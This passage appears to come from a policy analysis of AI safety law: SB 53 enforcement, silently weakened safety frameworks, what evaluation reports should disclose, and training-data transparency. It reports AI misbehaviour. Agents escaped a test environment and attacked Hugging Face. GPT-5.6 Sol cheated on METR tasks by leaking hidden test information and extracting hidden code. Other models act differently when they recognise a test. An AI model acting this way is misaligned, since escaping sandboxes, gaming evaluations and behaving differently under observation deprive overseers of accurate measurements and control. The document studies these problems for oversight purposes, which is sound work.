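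Precise numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework set a clear number but left room to argue about which models it covered.

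Google's framework has a vaguer trigger. The company promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode built on Gemini 3 Pro. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro itself had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model still applied, then said Google had run additional ones. An outsider could not easily tell from these answers whether Google had kept its promise.

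#### What the Attorney General did

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The misalignment safeguards came up again in July, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts then questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena that followed as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

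California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", but also of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering others. The state could try to prove the last two allegations without settling what the Preparedness Framework required. But the penalty for each violation would be lower than SB 53 allows. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the amount sought at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 1/400 of SB 53's cap.

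According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Bonta has not announced a separate case over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Changing a promise before breaking it

SB 53 lets a company rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Zhu measured how much a reader could learn about such revisions from the companies' explanations.

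The corpus contains the public versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where leading companies had promised to publish such frameworks. Zhu also collected the announcements, changelogs and redlines (copies with every edit marked) that came with each revision. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 instances of a commitment, meaning any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly.

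For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added it. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or the consequences of a result. For example, changing "must" to "may" counted as material, but correcting a typo did not.

The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of the change. If the explanation showed what had changed and in which direction, Zhu coded the change as announced. If it pointed to the commitment or its general class but gave no direction or substance, the change was partially announced. If it did neither, the change was silent. With M material changes in a revision, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the silent revision rate has two versions:

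strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The eight pairs that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. The developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no explanation.

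| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
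| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

The "silent" changes were made in public text, and a patient reader with both versions could have found every one. Still, some of them would matter a great deal in court. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A prosecutor could have tried to prove a doubling, but without that figure the company has much more room to argue that a speed-up was not substantial.

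Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all revisions loosened commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%, though that assumption is probably too generous to the companies, since a new commitment can be trivial.

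Developers also disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

#### How far to trust the numbers

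A Claude model did the first pass of the study's coding, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Claude models also did the reliability checks, so no human other than Zhu coded anything independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the two revisions that account for 165 of the 392 changes.

In the checks, the models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on how clearly a developer had announced them. On that second question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. On the same sample, the strict rate was 58% using the study's own codes and 52% and 55% using the other coders'.

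The lenient rate depended on judgement too. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, he moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, which alone lowers the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points. Both rates also dropped when Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Eight pairs are too few to show which kind of explanation works best, or whether SB 53 changed anything. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. The safest conclusion is that companies' explanations leave out many changes that would affect whether a company is found in breach, and a regulator who reads only the explanation will miss them.

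### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic openly gave up its best-known safety promise in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

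Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But a strict promise can make a company's reports less honest if the company also decides whether its model has the capabilities that trigger the promise.

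Anthropic explained the main change at length, but much of the revision was hard to follow from its explanation. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic did not mention in its explanation that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

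The pause promise may never have been binding under SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could drop the pause from its voluntary policy without changing the promises that California can enforce. The voluntary policy might still matter legally if Anthropic made a materially misleading statement about following it.

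Anthropic's changelog for its compliance framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal. Outsiders therefore cannot check Anthropic's account of what it changed.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires developers to explain why a framework changed. The EU Code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" could satisfy this without naming any commitment.

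Most of the evidence that a list of material changes would help comes from one revision. Zhu traced 61 commitments through Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries published with it did not identify two of them. A redline takes almost no effort to produce, but it marks a moved comma as prominently as a deleted safeguard, so a company could hide important edits among trivial ones. A list of material changes would prevent that if someone could penalize a company for omissions.

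A list of changes also helps a court only if the old versions survive. Zhu found nine cases where a company replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, and two of the replacements were material. If a company broke a promise in March and replaced the file in April, the state would need the March text. A duty to list changes would work better if companies also had to keep every dated version public.

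Neither duty would have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which everyone could read the text but disagreed about its meaning. To resolve it, the framework would have to specify which result triggers a safeguard, what the company must then do, and what happens when a test is inconclusive. Someone would also have to settle disagreements before release, and Gallagher points out that no independent body has that job.

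The main argument against holding companies strictly to their promises is that they would promise less. SB 53 prescribes the topics of a framework but leaves most of the substance to the company, which can avoid breaking specific commitments by not making any. Anthropic's two documents fit this prediction, since the more detailed commitments are in the one it did not offer for legal compliance. Strictness could also discourage cautious ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence that it deserved the rating. If every precautionary rating triggers the full set of binding safeguards, a developer with borderline results has a reason to choose a lower rating.

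This argument is stronger against heavy penalties for broken promises, or a ban on weakening them, than against a duty to list changes, because a company that must list its changes can still make them. Each weakening may attract more criticism, and some companies might respond by writing vaguer frameworks from the start, but Zhu's study cannot show how many would.

Companies can promise very little unless somebody else sets a minimum. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gallagher also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out the technical methods. A legislature can also write individual procedures itself. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI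 asked California to do this in August 2026. The company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A court would still have to decide how much monitoring was enough, but a company that had not monitored a training run at all could no longer defend itself by citing the wording of its own framework.

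## What a regulator needs to know about a model and its tests

Suppose a company promises to add safeguards before releasing any new model that completes more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model scores 20%, and the company reports the score and releases the model without the safeguards. Even if everyone agrees on what the promise means, the regulator can't tell from the score whether the company kept it.

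The company may have tested an older version of the model. It may have given the model one attempt at each task, when a real attacker could make fifty. Or it may have left out some runs because the test software crashed. Any of these choices could lower a score from 35% to 20% without making anything in the company's report false.

### Ten facts behind a test score

A regulator can work out what a report should contain by asking what could make the reported score misleading about whether the model is safe enough under the rule. This produces a list of ten facts.

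1. The exact version tested. Developers keep adjusting a model until its release and often afterwards, so a result from March may not hold for the model that customers use in May.
2. The computation used to train the model. This determines whether the law applies at all.
3. The tools and effort given to the model. Testers use the word *elicitation* for the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that can run code and reason at length may complete tasks that it fails when it has to answer at once.
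4. The number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.
5. Whether the safeguards were on. If the model refused to try, a low score shows how it treats an ordinary user. It does not show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.
6. The scoring rule, including what counts as a success and what happens to doubtful cases.
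7. The threshold, and the date on which the company fixed it. A company that sees the score first can choose a threshold just above it.
8. Every run, including those that failed or that the company discarded, with the reason for discarding them.
9. Who else tested the model, and with what access. An outsider who can only type questions into the finished product is more likely to miss a dangerous capability than one who can switch off its safeguards or read the company's records.
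10. Any signs that the model recognised the test, because it might behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it.

A regulator does not need all ten items for every rule. If the law only requires a test before release, the version and the date are enough. The full list matters most when a company relies on a low score for a dangerous capability. A high score needs less support, since a model that completes 40% of the hacking tasks with poor tools would probably complete at least as many with good ones. A high score can still mislead if the model cheated or the developer trained it on the test questions.

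### What a clean result can prove

Safety reports often rely on a negative finding, such as "we found no dangerous behaviour". The strength of this evidence depends on how many times the testers looked for such behaviour.

Let p be the true rate at which the model behaves dangerously under the conditions of the test, and let n be the number of independent attempts. The chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in any of them is

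(1 − p)^n

If p is high, a clean result would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all clean | Highest rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
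| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model gives no dangerous answers in ten attempts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. A regulator therefore needs to know the number of attempts as well as the result. When the number of clean attempts is large, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by that number, so a company needs about 300 clean attempts to show a rate below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for a widely used model, since 100,000 requests of the tested kind would lead to about 1,000 dangerous answers.

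The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and the model always fails a given task for the same reason, the testers have evidence about only ten tasks. The limit for other tasks of the same kind is then closer to 26% than to 1%.

Leaving out test runs can mislead a regulator more than running too few. If a model behaves dangerously in 10% of attempts and a company tests it in batches of ten, any one batch has a 35% chance of being clean, meaning it shows no dangerous behavior. If the company runs five batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 88%. A company that reported only a clean batch would be describing a real test accurately, but the full 50 attempts would contain five dangerous ones on average. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers rerun tests for good reasons, such as a broken tool, and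 may notice faults more easily in runs with unexpected results.

More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the limit then applies only to its behaviour in tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as concluding that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". A test report can give some idea of the size of the problem. If a model passed all 300 attempts but wrote in its reasoning during 240 of them that it was probably in a test, a cautious reader would count only the other 60, and the limit would rise from 1% to about 5%. Even that may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

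### How one model got three scores

The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure roughly reflects what a newly hired person without background knowledge could do in that time, on tasks that are tidier than most real work. A time horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day.

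GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model revealed information about the task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it decided to score such attempts.

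| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A safety framework might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 60 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is well below that threshold by the first method and far above it by the third. The second method's best estimate is above the threshold, but its interval runs from about a day and a half of work to more than five working years. A company that published only "11.3 hours" would be using METR's normal method and reporting its result correctly, but readers would have no way of knowing that another defensible method gave a figure more than 20 times as high.

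The best way to score cheating attempts depends on the purpose of the rule. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job, a cheating attempt is a failure, because the model did not do the work. If the rule is about cyberattacks, the regulator is worried partly about the model's ability to find and extract hidden files, and scoring the attempt as a failure would hide that ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks from which it would have learned the most.

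METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluation relied partly on the company's own numbers for the conclusion that mattered most under OpenAI's framework.

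METR's post is otherwise a useful template for a test report. METR lists what OpenAI gave it: the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR also discloses that the model showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment, which METR could see partly because it had the unedited reasoning. It praises OpenAI for not training the model against that reasoning, since such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions.

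The post leaves out some details. METR writes that it detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but does not give the rate. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester would need the exact wording to repeat the result.

METR did its evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about it. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. If METR had not disclosed these terms, a regulator might have given the evaluation more weight than METR thought it deserved.

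### What the laws require companies to report

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep and give to the authorities on request. Its second section, on evaluations, applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025). Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market, with details of how they identified, analysed and reduced its risks, according to the law firm BCLP.

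SB 53 requires a developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same template. The table compares these requirements with the ten facts.

| Fact | AI Act, Annex XI | Code of Practice, Model Report | SB 53 and RAISE, model report |
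|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Not specifically | Comparison of scores across versions | No |
| Training computation | Yes | In the Code's separate model documentation | No |
| Tools and effort | Only as part of the methodology | Yes | No |
| Number of attempts | Only as part of the methodology | Only as part of how the company ran the test | No |
| Safeguards on or off | Not specifically | Comparison of risk with safeguards and with full elicitation | No |
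| Scoring rule | Criteria and metrics | Yes | No |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | No | In the framework | In the framework |
| Failed and discarded runs | No | All relevant results, but no explicit mention of discarded runs | No |
| Outside testers and their access | Description of external adversarial testing, if any | Yes, including access | Extent of involvement only |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | No | Tests must limit deception by the model, but no specific duty to report signs | No |

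The American column is nearly empty because lawmakers chose to leave these details out. Future of Privacy Forum lists testing disclosure among the requirements that California removed while narrowing its bill. In the example at the start of this section, the company could probably meet the reporting duty by stating briefly that it tested the model for cyber risk, that the result was below its threshold, and that an outside firm took part. SB 53 forbids the company to make materially false or misleading statements, so a prosecutor could argue that a selective summary is misleading, but would first have to learn what the company had left out.

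California and New York could still obtain some of the missing facts. A company that promises in its framework to report the number of attempts breaks the law if it does not. New York's new office can also consider further reporting requirements, and the ten facts would be an obvious place to start.

The Code of Practice comes much closer to the full list. The Model Report has to explain how the company ran each relevant evaluation, how it scored the results and how it elicited the model's abilities. An appendix sets a standard for elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as requiring signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential attackers could do and how people will use the model. This can mean giving the model more computing time, better tools, further training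 or better prompts. A regulator can compare the company's description of what it did with this standard, but couldn't if the report contained only a score.

The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what a "success" or a "refusal" looked like. But five samples can easily miss an occasional problem. If the model cheated in 5% of its attempts, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the Code, and would probably need to whenever a result is close to a threshold.

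The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is weaker on when a company has to fix its threshold. A company's framework must describe and justify its risk tiers, its criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards that each tier would require. The company has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but this deadline can fall after testing. A company could learn in April that its model scores 28%, set the threshold at 30% in May, and release the model in June. The Code requires a version number and a date for each update, so the AI Office could notice the order of events if it also had the test dates.

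CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign it can show compliance in other ways, but the AI Office would then have to rely more on the Act's own documentation rules, which are much less specific, and on its power to demand further information.

There is good reason to keep some facts out of a published report. Few members of the public could use a list of every discarded run, and some details of a test for biological weapons would help someone build such a weapon. This is one argument for the shorter American report, but it does not justify withholding those facts from the state. What companies should record is also a separate question from what they may withhold from each audience.

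### How much companies disclose now

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the broadest measurement of what AI companies publish. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover its use after release.

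Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. This raised the average score by almost ten points, so companies evidently had unpublished information that they were willing to share when asked.

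The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle. The results for individual indicators are more useful to a safety regulator than the totals.

| Information disclosed about the company's main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
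| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties contracted to test for risk | 5 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Computation used for the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

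Companies are much more willing to publish what their models can do than what harm they might cause. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reports of risk could expose the company to lawsuits. Both kinds of test can mislead if the model saw the test material in training. It can score well on capability questions from memory, and it may look safer than it is on a refusal test.

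A regulator also needs to know how much computation was used to train a model, because the three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public documents rarely give this figure, so a regulator that relied on them would have to guess whether a model is covered. Only IBM and Writer, neither among the largest developers, disclosed the figure for their final training run. AI21 Labs published a figure of 6 × 10^23 in 2024, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and then stopped doing so. By outside estimates, the companies that use the most computation disclose the least about it.

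The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, made several stricter, and added new companies. Some of the decline is real, as the AI21 Labs example shows. The scores also reflect little of the newest laws' effect, because the companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the EU published its Code and California enacted SB 53.

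A disclosure index shows whether a regulator would have something to check, which is useful, but it can't show whether a model is safe. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the score measures what a company publishes, and a secretive company can still produce a good model. IBM earned points for disclosing its water use and organization chart, which matter to other readers but don't help anyone apply a safety threshold. A company can also earn the point for publishing risk results even if its test was poor.

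#### Scoring the promises

A company's safety framework should include the threshold, the seventh fact on the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it does by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework met the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One of two researchers, depending on the topic, gave each initial score, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

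The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since other industries took decades to develop these practices, and a low score does not mean that a company is breaking the law. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make much firmer commitments without inventing anything new.

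The criteria most relevant to a regulator describe two thresholds. The first is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test. The second is a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they must block. The company promises that if the model reaches the first, its safeguards will meet the second, and explains why this would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. A court could compare such a promise with two test results. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable meaning. The median score was 17% on the group of criteria for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes these thresholds. Even the best provisions combined would have scored only 39%, less than for any other group of criteria.

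Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that writes little down. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also checked only whether a framework had a threshold, not whether the threshold was sensible. The scores depend on the choice of criteria too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. All the researchers on the Stelling study worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

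Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since then, but a newer review does not suggest much improvement. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded no company above a C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

#### Matching the claim to the evidence

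Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper along with the evidence a reader would need to check it. For the claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the evidence would include the prompts, the instructions for judging the answers, the scoring scheme and the exact version of the model. For the claim that outside testers found that a model's help with weapons did not exceed a threshold, it would include the testing protocol, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it.

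The strength of a claim would depend on who could see the evidence for it. Evidence available to everyone could support ordinary scientific conclusions. Evidence too dangerous to publish could still support a strong claim, with qualifications, if a confidential panel could examine it. Evidence that could not be shared even in confidence could be mentioned as background, but could not be used to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

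Their paper makes an argument and contains no new measurements. It relies on the Transparency Index and other studies, and the researchers used their own judgement to rank claims by how easily others can reproduce them. Their example of a relatively open release that still fell short is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute also evaluated the model independently. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims, partly because Anthropic had redacted key sections. But Anthropic had also built a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents for one evaluation so that the test could be repeated under the same conditions, which suggests that some of the obstacles are practical.

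A regulator could use the same scale without waiting for a conference to adopt it. The company whose model scored 20% on the hacking tasks could keep those tasks secret from the public. But to use the score as proof that it needed no extra safeguards, it would have to give the regulator the model version, the attempts, the scoring rule and the discarded runs. If it refused, the regulator would treat the model as untested when applying the 30% threshold. This would give the company a reason to keep good records, because missing information would count against it.

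## What training-data disclosure can and cannot show

A model can pass a safety test because the questions and answers were in its training data. It can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious because its developer trained it on papers about the subject. Its training data may also include private medical records or images of child abuse. A regulator who wants to rule out any of this needs to know what data the developer used. The EU and California both require developers to publish information about training data, but lawmakers wrote those requirements for readers other than such a regulator.

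In the EU, copyright was the main concern. The public summary of training data is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The notice also mentions privacy, discrimination, research and competition, but not dangerous capabilities or safety tests. California's AB 2013 began as consumer protection. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a state Assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data was used to build an AI product. Bias, privacy and copyright came up as the bill advanced.

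Copyright and safety questions often need different evidence. A novelist wants to know whether one book was in the data, and a single copy proves that it was. A regulator checking a filter wants to know whether a whole class of documents was absent, including documents nobody has listed. Checking for test questions is more like looking for the novelist's book, because whoever wrote the test has the full list and can search for each question.

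### Levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures by what the developer provides. At the first level, the developer only describes the data, and at the second it gives some kind of access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | Safety question it can help answer | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, cleaning, whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Does the developer claim to have filtered the data? | Hardly at all from the finished model |
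| 1b. Supply chain information | How it collected or licensed the data, from whom, and who labelled it | Did the data come from sources likely to contain personal or illegal material? | Mostly through complaints from suppliers, workers or users |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether one document was in the data | Was this test question, or this person's record, in the data? | Only with access to the data |
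| 2b. Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | What does typical training data look like? | Partly, by testing whether the model trained on the samples |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | How much test, hazardous or personal material is there? | Yes, if the developer handed over everything |

A finished model's outputs are weak evidence of what it was trained on. The model may have memorised a document without ever reproducing it, so a search of its answers can miss documents that were in the training data. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which language models reproduced a text by assembling it from fragments, although none of its exact word sequences were in the training data. A dangerous protocol in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that protocol.

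A developer that grants full access could still hand over a cleaned copy of the data instead of the set it used. An inspector can test whether the model predicts the documents in that copy better than similar documents it wasn't trained on, but this only shows that the model was trained on the copy. To find out what the developer left out, the inspector would have to guess what to test for.

Cryptography may eventually let a developer publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that every training step used only that data. Shen and colleagues list this as a direction for research, not as something a regulator could require today. The methods are also exact, so even a trivially altered copy of a document would have a different fingerprint.

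### Checking a claim that dangerous documents are gone

Suppose a developer has ten billion documents, of which 50,000 explain how to make pathogens more dangerous. It runs a filter that catches 98% of them and trains its model on all the remaining documents, including the 1,000 the filter missed. In its published summary, it writes, "We used automated filters to remove documents on enhancing pathogens."

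The summary's statement that the developer ran a filter is true, but it would be true whether the filter caught 10% of the documents or 99.99%. Having the claim on record is useful because the company can't later deny that it promised to filter. But the summary contains no evidence that the filter worked, and an outsider with access only to the model couldn't establish that it ran at all.

A membership query, which checks whether a given document is in the training data, adds a lot here. If 2% of the 50,000 documents survived the filter, an outsider who asked about 200 of them chosen at random should get about four yes answers, and would have a 98% chance of getting at least one. If all 200 answers were no, the outsider could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of the class, or 750 documents, had survived.

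This depends on several conditions that are hard to meet. The outsider needs a fair sample of the dangerous documents, but would probably start with well-known papers in English, which a filter is most likely to catch. The query also has to recognise translations and paraphrases, which Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector will miss by searching only for matching strings of words. This problem is already a practical one, because a US court has let data owners inspect a developer's training data. The developer also runs the query on an index it controls, so an outsider without access to the data has to trust every "no". A "yes" is more believable, because the developer has little reason to invent one.

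Random samples help much less, although they reveal more text. The 1,000 remaining documents are one in ten million of the total, so even a random sample of a million documents would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Samples can show whether the data is mostly English or mostly web forums, but they are a bad way to look for rare material.

With full access, an inspector could run a different filter over the whole dataset and count what the first one missed. That would settle whether the developer had cleaned the dataset properly, but not whether the model is safe, because the model might work out the missing information from ordinary biology papers, or find the removed documents online if it has a search tool. The EU summary does not have to cover material a model looks up while in use, unless the model also learns from it.

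Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset doesn't guarantee an unbiased model and isn't required for one, since developers can correct for flawed data during training. Disclosing training data can therefore support a claim about safety, but it can't replace testing the model.

### The EU template

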